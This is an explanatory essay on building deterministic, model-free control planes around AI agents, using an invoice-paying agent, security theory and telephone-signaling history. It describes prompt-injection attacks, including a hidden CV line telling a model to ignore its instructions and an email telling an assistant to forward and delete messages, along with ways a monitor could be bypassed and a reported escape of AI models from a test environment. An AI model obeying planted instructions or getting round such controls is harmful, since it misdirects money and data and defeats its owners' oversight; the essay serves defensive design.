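# Keeping a deterministic, model-free control plane around AI agents

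## What an agent's control plane is

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools, step after step. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot send an email, open a file or move money. Ordinary software does those things at the model's request. Engineers call this software the harness, and it includes the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the tools, the permissions, the memory and the logs. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

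An agent's control plane is the set of decisions about whether to allow a requested action (such as a payment), which step comes next, and what the system keeps on record. In a typical agent, code makes some of these decisions and the model makes others. People who build agents disagree about whether code or the model should make more of them as models become more capable.

### How the loop runs

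Take a small building firm with forty suppliers and an agent that pays their invoices. The suppliers email their invoices to a shared inbox. The agent has four tools: one reads the inbox, one looks up purchase orders, one sends payments from the firm's bank account, and one edits the file of supplier details. The owner has written a page of instructions, which amount to "pay what matches an order and ask me about the rest". One pass goes like this:

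1. The harness puts together the owner's instructions, a description of each tool and a record of everything so far, and sends it all to the model. This text is the model's context.
2. The model produces either a message or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to do something: here, the name `send_payment` with a supplier, an amount of $1,840 and an account number.
3. The harness checks the request against whatever limits it has, and runs it if it passes.
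4. The harness adds the result, perhaps a payment reference or an error, to the context and goes back to step 1.

*How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description and results but never the code behind it, so the firm's bank password can stay in the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no tool call.

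A few tools fit the pattern less neatly. For example, Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, in an inner loop capped at a set number of rounds, and the customer's software usually receives a record of the searches only after they finish. Anthropic's code, rather than the customer's, still sits between the model and the search.

### Permissioning, routing and persistence

Permissioning means deciding whether a tool call may run. When the model requests a payment of $1,840 to a timber merchant, something has to allow it, block it or hold it for the owner.

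Routing means deciding which step, tool, model or sub-agent gets the work next, and when the work is finished. For example, an invoice with no matching purchase order could go back to the supplier with a question, to the bookkeeper, or to the payment step anyway.

The least noticeable of these decisions are about persistence, which covers what the system writes to storage that outlasts the current step or session, and who may change it. For example, the system might receive an email saying that the timber merchant has changed banks. If the system saves the new account number in the supplier file, every later payment to that merchant will go to that account, including payments that pass every check.

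The term "control plane" comes from networking. *You Only Need Your Transformer 25% of the Time* (2026) gives the usual example, software-defined networking, in which the control plane chooses routes and the data plane forwards packets. In an agent, the control plane decides what may happen, where work goes next and what is stored, while the data plane is the model's reading, reasoning and writing. For example, when an agent processes a scanned invoice, the model reads the total and the control plane decides whether the payment is allowed.

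*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to an operating system, where an ordinary program cannot access the disk directly and must go through the kernel, the privileged core of the system, which can refuse the request. The paper defines the control plane as deterministic code. It seems better to define it by its job, because then one can ask whether code or the model does that job. In the plain loop, they share it. The model does some of the routing, since Anthropic's guide lets Claude choose when to call a tool and which one, and in Codex the model ends a turn by requesting nothing further. Persistence is shared too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each conversation by loading instruction files written by people and, according to Anthropic's page on memory, notes that Claude has written for itself from users' corrections.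 An engineer who wants no model anywhere in an agent's control plane therefore generally has to build it that way.

Permissioning is where code has the firmest hold. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, break step 3 of the loop into its parts. The model proposes an action from a fixed list of types, a checker that contains no language model decides, and a trusted adapter turns an approved proposal into the real call. They write the checker as a function:

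$$\sigma(\text{action}, \text{parameters}, \text{context}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

For the timber invoice, the action is a payment, and the parameters are the payee, the amount and the account. Context here means the information available to the checker, not the model's text, and it includes the open purchase orders and the day's spending so far. Security engineers call this kind of checkpoint a reference monitor if it checks every access, cannot be tampered with and is small enough to verify.

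The model still supplies the parameters. It read $1,840 off the scan and may have misread the figure. A rule about amounts doesn't help unless the harness can check the amount against an independent source, such as the purchase order.

### Deterministic is not the same as model-free

A decision procedure is deterministic if it always gives the same decision for the same input and rules. It is model-free if it contains no trained model. People often say "deterministic" when they mean both, but a procedure can have either property without the other.

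Start with a classifier. The firm could show a second language model each proposed payment along with the email behind it, and have that model answer "allow" or "block". Language models normally pick their words partly at random. For each candidate token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

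$T$ is a setting called temperature. As it approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one and the randomness disappears. If we ignore small numerical differences between computers, which can tip a near-tie, the same email and payment always get the same verdict at temperature zero. The classifier is then deterministic but not model-free.

Now a rule table, which the harness reads from the top, stopping at the first line that applies:

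| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| The account number differs from the one on file | Block |
| No open purchase order matches | Ask the owner |
| The amount is above $2,000 | Ask the owner |
| Anything else | Allow |

The table is deterministic and model-free. The owner can read its four lines and work out the verdict on any possible invoice, whereas someone has to run the classifier to learn its verdict on a new email. A fraudster who rewords an email may change the classifier's verdict but not the table's, because the table doesn't take the email's prose as input. Determinism in the classifier even helps the fraudster slightly, since wording that gets past a frozen classifier once will get past it every time.

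A control plane can also be model-free without being deterministic. For example, a harness might randomly select one payment in twenty for the owner to inspect, and nobody would object to the randomness.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, argues that one non-deterministic component cannot serve as a trustworthy control for another. Madatha's own controls consist of hashing, pattern matching, a state machine and set arithmetic, so the requirement in practice is that controls use no model. Determinism alone would also allow a classifier run at temperature zero. Madatha describes installation checks, lists of blocked commands and moves between project phases as deterministic. The record that ties each requirement to a file and a test is not enforced deterministically, because it relies on the agent to report what it did, and an audit reviews it afterwards.

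A deterministic rule can also be a bad one. In Claude Code, a user can forbid commands that begin with `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. Anthropic notes in its permissions documentation that this rule doesn't block the same command written as `git -C . push`. Because the rule is deterministic, it will miss that version every time. For limits that must hold however the command is written, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, an operating-system boundary that restricts which files, networks and processes a program can reach.

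### Writing a policy and enforcing it

A language model can write most of the rule table without taking part in any decision to pay. The firm could give a model two years of paid invoices and ask it to draft the rules. The bookkeeper would read the draft, delete one line, lower a limit and save the file. Ordinary code would then apply the file to each payment. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) describes a similar design called Compiled AI, in which the model works in an earlier phase and a validated product of that phase then runs deterministically.

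Claude Code has a small, everyday example of a control plane in which a person sets the rules. When the harness pauses for approval of a shell command, the user can choose "yes, and don't ask again". The harness then saves a rule to a settings file, and code applies it in later sessions. The code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule.

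The separation holds only while the model can't change the enforced copy of a rule. If the invoice agent can edit the file that contains its own payment limit, code will enforce whatever limit the model last wrote there. This problem is easy to miss in a design review that looks at tool calls one at a time. The model can still write rules, provided that someone reviews each one before it takes effect and the model can't change it afterwards without review.

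### Prompt injection, and why an instruction is a request

The control plane is necessary even if the owner's page of instructions includes "never pay an account that is not on file", because that sentence reaches the model as text in the same context as the suppliers' emails.

A prompt injection is text, planted in what an agent reads, that the model takes for an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets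 the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Labels that mark one passage as the owner's and another as a supplier's do not create that separation either, because, as Bhattarai and Vu note, the labels are themselves tokens, and an attacker can type them.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a confusable deputy, a privileged party that someone without privileges can persuade to act for them. The timber merchant has no access to the firm's bank account, but the agent that reads the merchant's emails does. OpenAI, writing about its own browser agent, lists emails, attachments and calendar invitations among the places where planted instructions can appear, and sending money among the possible results. Crude commands such as "ignore your instructions" are no longer the main worry.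 OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which deceives people with plausible stories. For the building firm, that could be a polite notice about a change of bank, with the right logo and a real order number.

Models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that Anthropic calls its Opus 5 model nearly immune to prompt injection inside Anthropic's own software. But *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in June of that year a researcher from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". A more resistant model is more likely to follow the owner's sentence about unknown accounts. The sentence is still a request, though, because nothing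 outside the model stops the payment when the model gets it wrong.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes an instruction in a project file as a preference and a permission rule as a control. Many harnesses need both. Codex sends the model a written description of its sandbox, including which folders it may write to, and separately has the operating system enforce the sandbox on shell commands. The description presumably helps the model avoid attempts that will fail, but deleting it would not weaken the enforcement. Bolin adds that the Codex sandbox does not cover tools from outside providers, which must enforce their own limits.

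### Three positions

Some writers, including Madatha, Bhattarai and Vu, want no model in the control plane at all. They want a guarantee that a forbidden payment, for example, never runs, whatever an email contains or the model outputs, and they count a single counterexample as failure. Bhattarai and Vu claim only this guarantee, and they grant that a permitted action can still do harm. Others apply rules first and send the cases that the rules leave open to an approval classifier, a model that judges whether another model's proposed action may run. Claude Code's auto mode and the approval reviewer in Codex both work roughly this way. This group measures success by how rarely harmful actions get through and how rarely the person in charge is interrupted. A third group expects control logic to shrink as models improve, because rules written around a weak model's mistakes are no longer needed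 once the mistakes stop. The closest existing example is Mini-SWE-Agent, a coding harness of about 100 lines that Barbaste and colleagues examined. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. For this group, success would mean that the agent works at least as well with less code around it and does no more harm.

These standards would treat the email about the timber merchant's new bank differently. With no model in the control plane, code blocks the payment because the account is not on file, and the merchant waits until the owner has telephoned, even if the notice is genuine. Under rules first, a classifier might read the notice and release the payment, and its designers would accept a few wrong releases in exchange for speed. With the control logic removed, the paying model handles the notice itself, perhaps by looking up the merchant's old number and asking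 the owner to ring it, and no other check would stop the payment if the model judged wrongly.

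## What security theory says outside enforcement can guarantee

The theory of how to contain an untrusted program grew out of a problem the US Air Force faced in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but worried that users with a legitimate login might write programs to take over the machine or read other people's secrets. The theory assumes very little about the untrusted program, so most of it carries over to AI agents. It also shows that no monitor can enforce certain policies, including some that the owner of the building firm would care about most.

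### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's proposal for a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorized uses. The list can be a table with a row for each party that acts, a column for each thing it might act on, and the permitted uses in the cells. The invoice agent's row would have "read" under the inbox and the purchase orders, "pay" under the bank account and, if the owner is careful, only "read" under the supplier file.

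Anderson required a reference monitor to resist tampering, check every access and be small enough to verify, and gave a reason for each requirement. If a program can alter the monitor, the checks are worthless. A program allowed to skip the checks becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. If the monitor is too big to analyze completely, nobody can know that it works in every case.

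Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while the operating system did work on the program's behalf. Even if the operating system counted as the monitor during that work, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze. The invoice agent could fail in a similar way if it also had a general tool for running shell commands, and those commands could read a file containing the bank password. The check on `send_payment` would still work, but the agent could send money without going through it.

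Only the size requirement counts against putting a model in the monitor. An approval classifier can run on a separate machine that the model making payments can't reach, and the harness can call it before every payment. But nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and establish what verdict it will give on every possible email. Tegmark and Omohundro, who want mathematical proofs of AI safety, concede in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that the inner workings of language models look too messy for easy formal verification.

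Testing doesn't fill this gap. The Air Force had used "tiger teams", hired attackers who try to break into a system so that its owner can fix it. No known team had failed to break in, and Anderson pointed out that a failure would show only that the system's security was unknown, because the result depends so much on who is on the team. Similarly, if an approval classifier withstands a thousand attack emails, that is useful evidence about those emails and others like them, but its security against other attacks is still unknown.

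### Design principles that bear on agents

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They offered the principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and described them as warnings rather than absolute rules.

One of them, fail-safe defaults, exposes a weakness in the building firm's four-line rule table. The table lists reasons to stop a payment and ends with "anything else: allow". Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing the conditions for permission and refusing everything else. If a new supplier has no account on file, the line that blocks a payment when the account "differs from the one on file" may not apply, because there is nothing to compare, and the last line could then allow the payment. If the table instead allowed a payment only when the account matches the one on file, the missing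 account would stop the payment. Somebody would complain, and the firm would fix the rule. Mistakes in a list of prohibitions tend to let things through, and people may not notice them for a long time.

Least privilege means giving each program only the powers its job needs. An agent that pays invoices doesn't need to edit the supplier file, so it shouldn't have a tool for doing so. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys for a sensitive action and giving them to different holders, so that no single accident or deception is enough to trigger it. Changing bank details, for example, could require both a request from the agent and a confirmation from the owner's phone.

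Complete mediation requires every access to be checked, and saved approvals need caution because they can become outdated. If the owner chose "don't ask again" for the timber merchant and the firm later drops that merchant, the saved permission must also be revoked.

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security work, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A reference monitor depends most on simplicity and complete mediation.

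### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A simple rule enforced on every access can still fail, because a program may use one party's authority to carry out another party's request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

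The compiler's code was correct when written, but it became unsafe when Tymshare gave it the extra permission. It then had authority from two sources, the customer and its own license, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare tried adding more rules, and Hardy recalls that the conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities, an idea from the 1960s. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object together with the right to use it. The system keeps each program's capabilities in a list that the program can't edit, and the program picks one by its position in the list. The customer would give the compiler a capability to write to the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file wouldn't have a capability to do so, and couldn't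 give the compiler one.

The invoice agent is a deputy of the same kind. Its `send_payment` tool takes an account number as text, which can come from a supplier's email, and pays that account using the firm's authority over its own bank account. With capabilities, the harness would keep a list of approved payees and let the model refer to them only by handle. Handle 7, for example, would both identify the timber merchant's account and carry the right to pay it. The model couldn't turn an account number from an email into a handle.

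Even with this protection, a planted instruction could still lead the model to pay handle 12 instead of handle 7, or to pay for timber that never arrived. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of invoice-paying agents on a small, formally verified operating-system kernel. Alhindi notes that a capability determines which functions an agent may call but not whether a particular call is right.

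### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) made the limits of monitoring precise. It considers any mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a policy. This class includes reference monitors and firewalls. A harness instead refuses the step and lets the program try something else, but this doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

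Such a monitor has only the steps so far to go on. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "this bad thing never happens". Let $P$ be the set of allowed runs, $\sigma$ a run, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps and $\tau$ any continuation. $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

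$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

A rule is a safety property if every run it forbids has a finite beginning that no later step can correct. "Never pay an account that is not on file" is a safety property because the violation is complete once the payment goes out. "Every genuine invoice eventually gets paid" is not, because the firm could still pay after any delay.

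The policy "The agent's emails never reveal the firm's bank balance" is unenforceable for a different reason. An email asking for more time reveals something about the balance only if the agent would have written a different email with plenty of money in the account. The monitor can't observe that other run. Schneider notes that it can still enforce a stricter policy instead, such as a ban on all emails after the agent has read the balance.

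Even some safety properties can't be enforced. A violation of "Pay approved invoices within 30 days" happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't keep the deadline from passing. Schneider recognized this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built it into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. At the building firm, a monitor can prevent an outgoing payment but can only observe an incoming email or the passing of a day. This kind of enforcement can stop a bad payment but can't make a good one happen. A harness that refuses every payment would never make a forbidden one, so Basin and colleagues require both soundness (the monitor stops every violation) and transparency (it never stops a run that complies).

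### An automaton for "no payment before approval"

Schneider represents an enforceable policy as a security automaton, which has a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. Before the program takes a step, the monitor looks for a move that fits the step. If there is none, the step doesn't happen. Here is one for a single invoice:

| Current state | The owner approves | The agent pays | Any other step |
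|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Go to Approved | No move, so stop | Stay in Waiting |
| Approved | Stay in Approved | Go to Waiting | Stay in Approved |

Suppose the agent reads the email and looks up the purchase order, the owner approves, and the agent pays. The automaton stays in Waiting for the first two steps, moves to Approved, and has a move for the payment, so the payment goes through. Now suppose the agent reads the email and tries to pay before the owner has approved. The automaton is in Waiting and has no move for a payment, so the monitor stops the payment. It does so even if the owner was about to approve, because its decision can depend only on what has already happened, and the owner might have refused. Each payment returns the automaton to Waiting, so one approval can't cover two payments.

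The table is only as reliable as the match between its column headings and real events. "The owner approves" has to mean a click that the model can't produce, for the exact payee and amount. "The agent pays" has to cover every way the agent could move money out of the firm, including refunds, standing orders and gift cards. Schneider warns about this using the example of a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The policy works only if someone has found every way of sending a message, and some may be deep inside the system.

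A monitor can't enforce "pay only invoices the owner would want paid" when the owner's wishes depend on facts it can't observe. Suppose the timber merchant sends an invoice for $1,840 on two occasions, each with a matching order. On one occasion the timber is fine. On the other it arrives split, and the owner tells the yard foreman not to pay for it. Every step the monitor can observe is the same both times, so any automaton will reach the same state and give the same verdict, although the policy requires different ones. More states wouldn't help, because the owner's refusal never entered the record. The harness could ask the owner, but it would then be enforcing "no payment before approval" again.

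These conditions don't require the monitor to be model-free. Schneider lets a move depend on any computable yes-or-no test, and Basin and colleagues ask for a deterministic procedure that always reaches an answer. An approval classifier running at temperature zero meets both conditions. A monitor built on it would flawlessly enforce the policy "make no payment that this classifier rejects", but nobody can say in advance which payments the classifier will reject. The theoretical case for keeping models out of the monitor therefore rests on Anderson's demand that the monitor be completely analyzed, and Schneider's theorem adds little to it.

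Schneider's work also allows for a model alongside the rules. Monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so adding one can never permit what another forbids. The firm could put a classifier behind its rule table without losing any guarantee, provided the classifier can only add refusals. If the classifier can also release payments the table has blocked, the guarantee about those payments is lost.

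### Whether the guarantee survives more able models

The main attraction of outside enforcement is that the guarantee doesn't mention the model's ability. If the monitor is sound and the model can act only through it, then

$$\text{for every model } M:\quad \text{Runs}(M \text{ behind the monitor}) \subseteq P$$

The guarantee covers every model, including those nobody has built yet. A more capable model may propose a cleverer payment than a weak one, but the code still compares the proposed account number with the one on file and refuses the payment if they don't match.

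Tegmark and Omohundro make the most general version of this argument. However intelligent a system becomes, they write, it can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They propose hardware that runs only programs that come with a proof that they meet a formal specification. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof doesn't require trusting whoever produced it. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize, and said a proof checker takes about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark also reported that AI systems given only a specification could produce verified code 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of the time in Lean, a proof assistant. If such rates keep rising, more able models will make trustworthy control code easier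 to produce, which is a reason to expect more of it.

Lin and colleagues also treat the separation as lasting. In their architecture, a probabilistic plane determines what can be computed and a deterministic plane determines what should be computed. They compare the interfaces between layers to a processor's instruction set, which has let decades-old programs run on chips with entirely new designs. The comparison shows that a stable interface can outlast many generations of hardware, but not that this particular one will last. They describe their paper as a conceptual survey with no new experiments.

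Engineers have proved that seL4, the kernel that Alhindi used, enforces its access rules, although the proofs assume correct hardware and don't cover leaks through timing. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a safety proof for a real-world system could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories, and that a design simple enough to prove safe would probably need an infeasible amount of computing. His objection is strong against a proof that a general AI will always behave well, but much weaker against a proof that a few thousand lines of code enforce an access rule.

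Even a modest guarantee depends on several conditions, including a correct policy. People are responsible for that even in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, where they write the specification with AI assistance. The building firm's policy table, for example, requires the owner's approval for any payment above $2,000. If a $6,000 purchase order stays open after part payment, four payments of $1,500 would each go through without that approval. A more able model is more likely to find that sequence, whether it is following a planted instruction or trying to get a supplier paid quickly.

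The monitor must also be impossible to bypass. Anderson's concept assumes that the system knows who each user is and that the communication lines are secure, so a thief with the owner's phone can approve anything. An agent that can email the bookkeeper can also bypass the monitor by asking the bookkeeper to make the payment by hand.

Finally, the enforcement code has to be sound, and most of it has not been proved so. Alhindi cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the one proxy that connected it to the outside. Tegmark and Omohundro expect such failures wherever a proof is missing, because a sufficiently capable and hostile system will probably find the flaw.

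If a monitor is fixed and correct, a stronger model has no advantage against it. But nearly all monitors probably contain a few mistakes, and a stronger model is better at finding them. This seems to favor small monitors and short policies more than any particular amount of control code. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

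### Can an unreliable component be a control?

Madatha asserts, without deriving it, that one non-deterministic component can't be a trustworthy control on another. This is false as a general principle. If a firm inspects one payment in twenty at random, a thief who slips in 45 false payments has about a 90% chance of having at least one inspected, since $1 - 0.95^{45} \approx 0.90$. The control works because random selection keeps the thief from knowing which payments to avoid.

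Two fallible checkers can also be much better than one. Suppose the paying model proposes a bad payment in 1 case out of 100, and a second model misses 1 bad payment in 50. If their errors are independent, a bad payment gets through in 1 case out of 5,000. The two-key principle uses the same reasoning. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples of it is the rule that two people, who are not deterministic either, must both give the command to fire a nuclear weapon.

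The weak point is independence. Let $a$ be the rate at which the paying model proposes bad payments. The rate of bad payments that get through is

$$a \times \Pr(\text{checker misses it} \mid \text{payer proposed it})$$

If both models read the same persuasive email, the checker might miss half of the first model's errors instead of one in fifty, and 1 case in 200 would then get through. The firm can make these shared errors less likely by showing the checker only the proposed payment and the purchase order, not the supplier's email.

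Attackers can also choose their emails and try again. If a checker misses each attempt independently with probability 1 in 50, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. A correct rule about accounts on file stops all hundred attempts. Madatha is right that a measured error rate is a poor substitute for a rule when the firm can't tolerate the harm even once and a rule can describe it exactly.

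Many decisions don't fit that description, and for those the usual alternative to a model is a person. The building firm's table sends unmatched invoices and large payments to the owner, who may approve a payment on Friday afternoon that they would have questioned on Monday morning. A strict reading of the principle would rule out human overseers too, although Madatha cites standards that call for them. The automaton guarantees that an approval came before the payment, whoever gave it, but not that the approver was paying attention. The choice between the owner and a second model therefore depends on their measured error rates and on what each can find out. For example, the owner can go to the yard and look at the timber, which isn't possible for a model that reads only the invoice and the order.

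## Separating control from traffic in telephone, computer and cloud networks

Telephone engineers separated control from content decades before AI agents existed, and the designers of computer and cloud networks later did something similar. Their experience adds to security theory a record of what separation fixed, what drawbacks it had and how it failed in daily use.

### Control tones on the voice line

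In the mid-twentieth century, American long-distance exchanges controlled calls with tones on the same circuits that carried voices. Engineers call this in-band signaling. A steady tone of 2,600 hertz marked a circuit as idle, and a pair of tones from a set of six represented each digit of the destination number.

Callers could make these tones too. A caller would dial a toll-free number and play a 2,600-hertz tone into the mouthpiece. The distant exchange treated the tone as a hang-up and reset the circuit, but the caller's own exchange still registered a free call in progress. When the tone stopped, the distant exchange waited for a new number, and the caller played the tones for one. People built "blue boxes" to generate the tones, and a whistle that came free with a breakfast cereal happened to produce the 2,600-hertz one.

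AT&T, which ran the network, could change the tones or try to keep them secret. It also searched its billing records for suspiciously long toll-free calls. These searches caught some people, but sounds a caller put on the line could still act as commands.

The lasting fix was to send call-control signals over a separate channel, which a whistle on the voice circuit couldn't reach. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) describes the data links that AT&T's Bell System introduced between computer-controlled exchanges in May 1976. To set up a call, one exchange sent another a short digital message over the data link with the destination number and the number of the voice circuit to use.

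Preventing fraud was a small part of the motive. Ritchie and Menard give it half a sentence and say more about speed. A long-distance call could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, mostly because of the signaling, and they expected the new system to cut this to about two seconds once local exchanges joined it. Bell had already tried separate signaling between New York and Philadelphia in 1922, but the mechanical equipment cost too much to maintain for the idea to spread far.

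Telephone networks separated control from speech only between exchanges. An ordinary phone still sent dialed digits over the same wire as speech, but the local exchange treated those digits only as a request to call a number and wrote the control message itself. An agent loop already works in roughly the same way, since the model's text goes only to the harness, which makes the actual tool call.

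### The same flaw inside a language model

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier argues that language models have the same flaw as the old phone network because they receive instructions and data in one stream. Developers can block each attack once they learn of it, much as AT&T could change a tone, but they can't block the whole class of attacks. One of his examples is an email with instructions for an AI assistant to forward the three most interesting recent messages to an attacker, then delete them and the email itself.

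CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, draws the same parallel with telephone tones. It also recalls a story about an actor who secretly added a wedding vow to a colleague's copy of the script. The colleague spoke the line on set, and the words alone did not show whether they were part of the play or a real promise.

Separating control from traffic, as telephone networks do, isn't possible inside a language model. A phone switch can route a call without interpreting the conversation, but people use a language model because what it reads changes what it does. The essay predicts that a researcher will someday find a way to separate the two paths. Until then, it suggests access controls around the model and, for some jobs, a narrower system. For instance, a traffic camera that only reads license plates is hard to manipulate with instructions written on a sign.

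Databases offer a more recent comparison, and here the cure was exact. Suppose the building firm has a supplier search box, and its software pastes whatever a person types between the quotation marks of this command:

`SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = '...'`

Someone who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every supplier. This attack is called SQL injection because the command is written in SQL. A parameterized query prevents it. The software first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The software sends the typed text separately, as a value, so the database only looks for a supplier with that exact name.

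The placeholder works because the database never has to interpret the name, whereas the invoice agent has to interpret the email. David C, of the National Cyber Security Centre, reviews the main research approaches to prompt injection: detecting attempts, training models to give instructions priority, and marking which text is data. All of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, so they can make attacks rarer but can't rule them out.

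Even though SQL injection has an exact fix, the fix took a long time to spread. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the problem. David C warns of a similar wave of breaches from AI applications, and recommends deterministic safeguards, with no language model in them, that limit what the whole system can do. David C also cites a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, while the invoice agent reads the timber merchant's email, it could submit an invoice, as the merchant may, but it couldn't send a payment.

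### Controllers, switches and declared states

In older computer networks, each switch had its own software for choosing routes, and administrators spread access rules across many devices. Software-defined networking moves routing and access decisions to a central controller. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi et al., 2026) traces the approach to two research systems, SANE (2006) and Ethane (2007). An administrator writes a policy such as "host A can reach service B". In Ethane, if a switch's table has no entry for the first packet of a new connection, the switch sends the packet to the controller. The controller checks the policy, chooses a path and adds an entry to the table of every switch on that path. Later packets only need to match the entry, so the switches never interpret the policy.

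In Kubernetes, an open-source system from Google for running programs across many machines, an operator submits a file that declares the desired state, such as three running copies of a web server. One component checks the file and stores it. Small programs called controllers then repeatedly compare the stored description with what is running and act on any difference. If a machine running one of the copies fails, a controller finds only two and requests another. A scheduler picks a machine, and software on that machine starts the program. The operator doesn't have to plan for each way a copy might disappear.

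The invoice agent has a rough counterpart for each of these parts:

| In the network | In the invoice agent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Voices or packets | Emails and the model's own text | A switch can ignore the contents, but the model has to interpret them |
| A switch's table | The rule table that the harness checks | A switch matches a few fixed fields, and no field records whether a notice about a new bank is genuine |
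| The controller | Whoever writes and distributes the rules | A controller has a map of its whole network, but nobody has a map of everything a supplier might do |
| The declared state | "One payment for each approved invoice" | Kubernetes can stop a surplus program, but the firm may not get a surplus payment back |

The comparison is weakest at the rule table, because a switch does a lookup, while many of an agent's decisions need judgment. A lookup is enough to check an account number against the file, but not to decide whether to pay for timber that arrived split. Designers can use the comparison to help choose where to put a checkpoint, but not to measure how many of an agent's decisions the checkpoint could settle.

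Copying the Kubernetes loop for payments would also be risky. Suppose a program compares approved invoices with the bank's list of payments, and the list is an hour behind. If the timber invoice was paid within that hour, the program finds no record of the payment and pays it again, perhaps several times before the list catches up. The usual precaution is to attach a unique reference to each payment so the bank can reject duplicates.

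### What separation cost

When signaling tones and voices shared a telephone circuit, successful signaling also proved that the circuit worked. Once signaling moved to a separate channel, exchanges could finish setting up a call on a dead voice circuit. Dahlbom and Ryan, in the same journal issue as Ritchie and Menard, describe the remedy, a test on every call in which one exchange sends a tone down the voice path and the other loops it back. An agent's harness needs a comparable test, because a record of an approved payment doesn't show that the money arrived.

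A much larger failure occurred on January 15, 1990, when a fault spread through AT&T's long-distance network over the signaling links. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reprints the company's explanation. In mid-December AT&T had loaded new software into all 114 of its main long-distance switches. On January 15 the New York switch had a minor equipment fault, stopped taking calls for a few seconds while it reset, and resumed. Under the new software, neighboring switches treated its first call message as a sign that it was back. If a second message arrived while a neighbor was still updating its records, the neighbor's software failed and the switch shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem. When that switch came back, its own messages caused the same failure in its neighbors. The disruption lasted about nine hours and cut AT&T's capacity by half, according to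 the Los Angeles Times (1991).

The component that failed was ordinary code with no model in it. Identical copies of a program share all of their errors, while two models that read the same email may share some of theirs. The separate channel did not become safe over time. Time reported on a run of regional phone outages in 1991, which the maker of the signaling equipment blamed on flaws in its own software.

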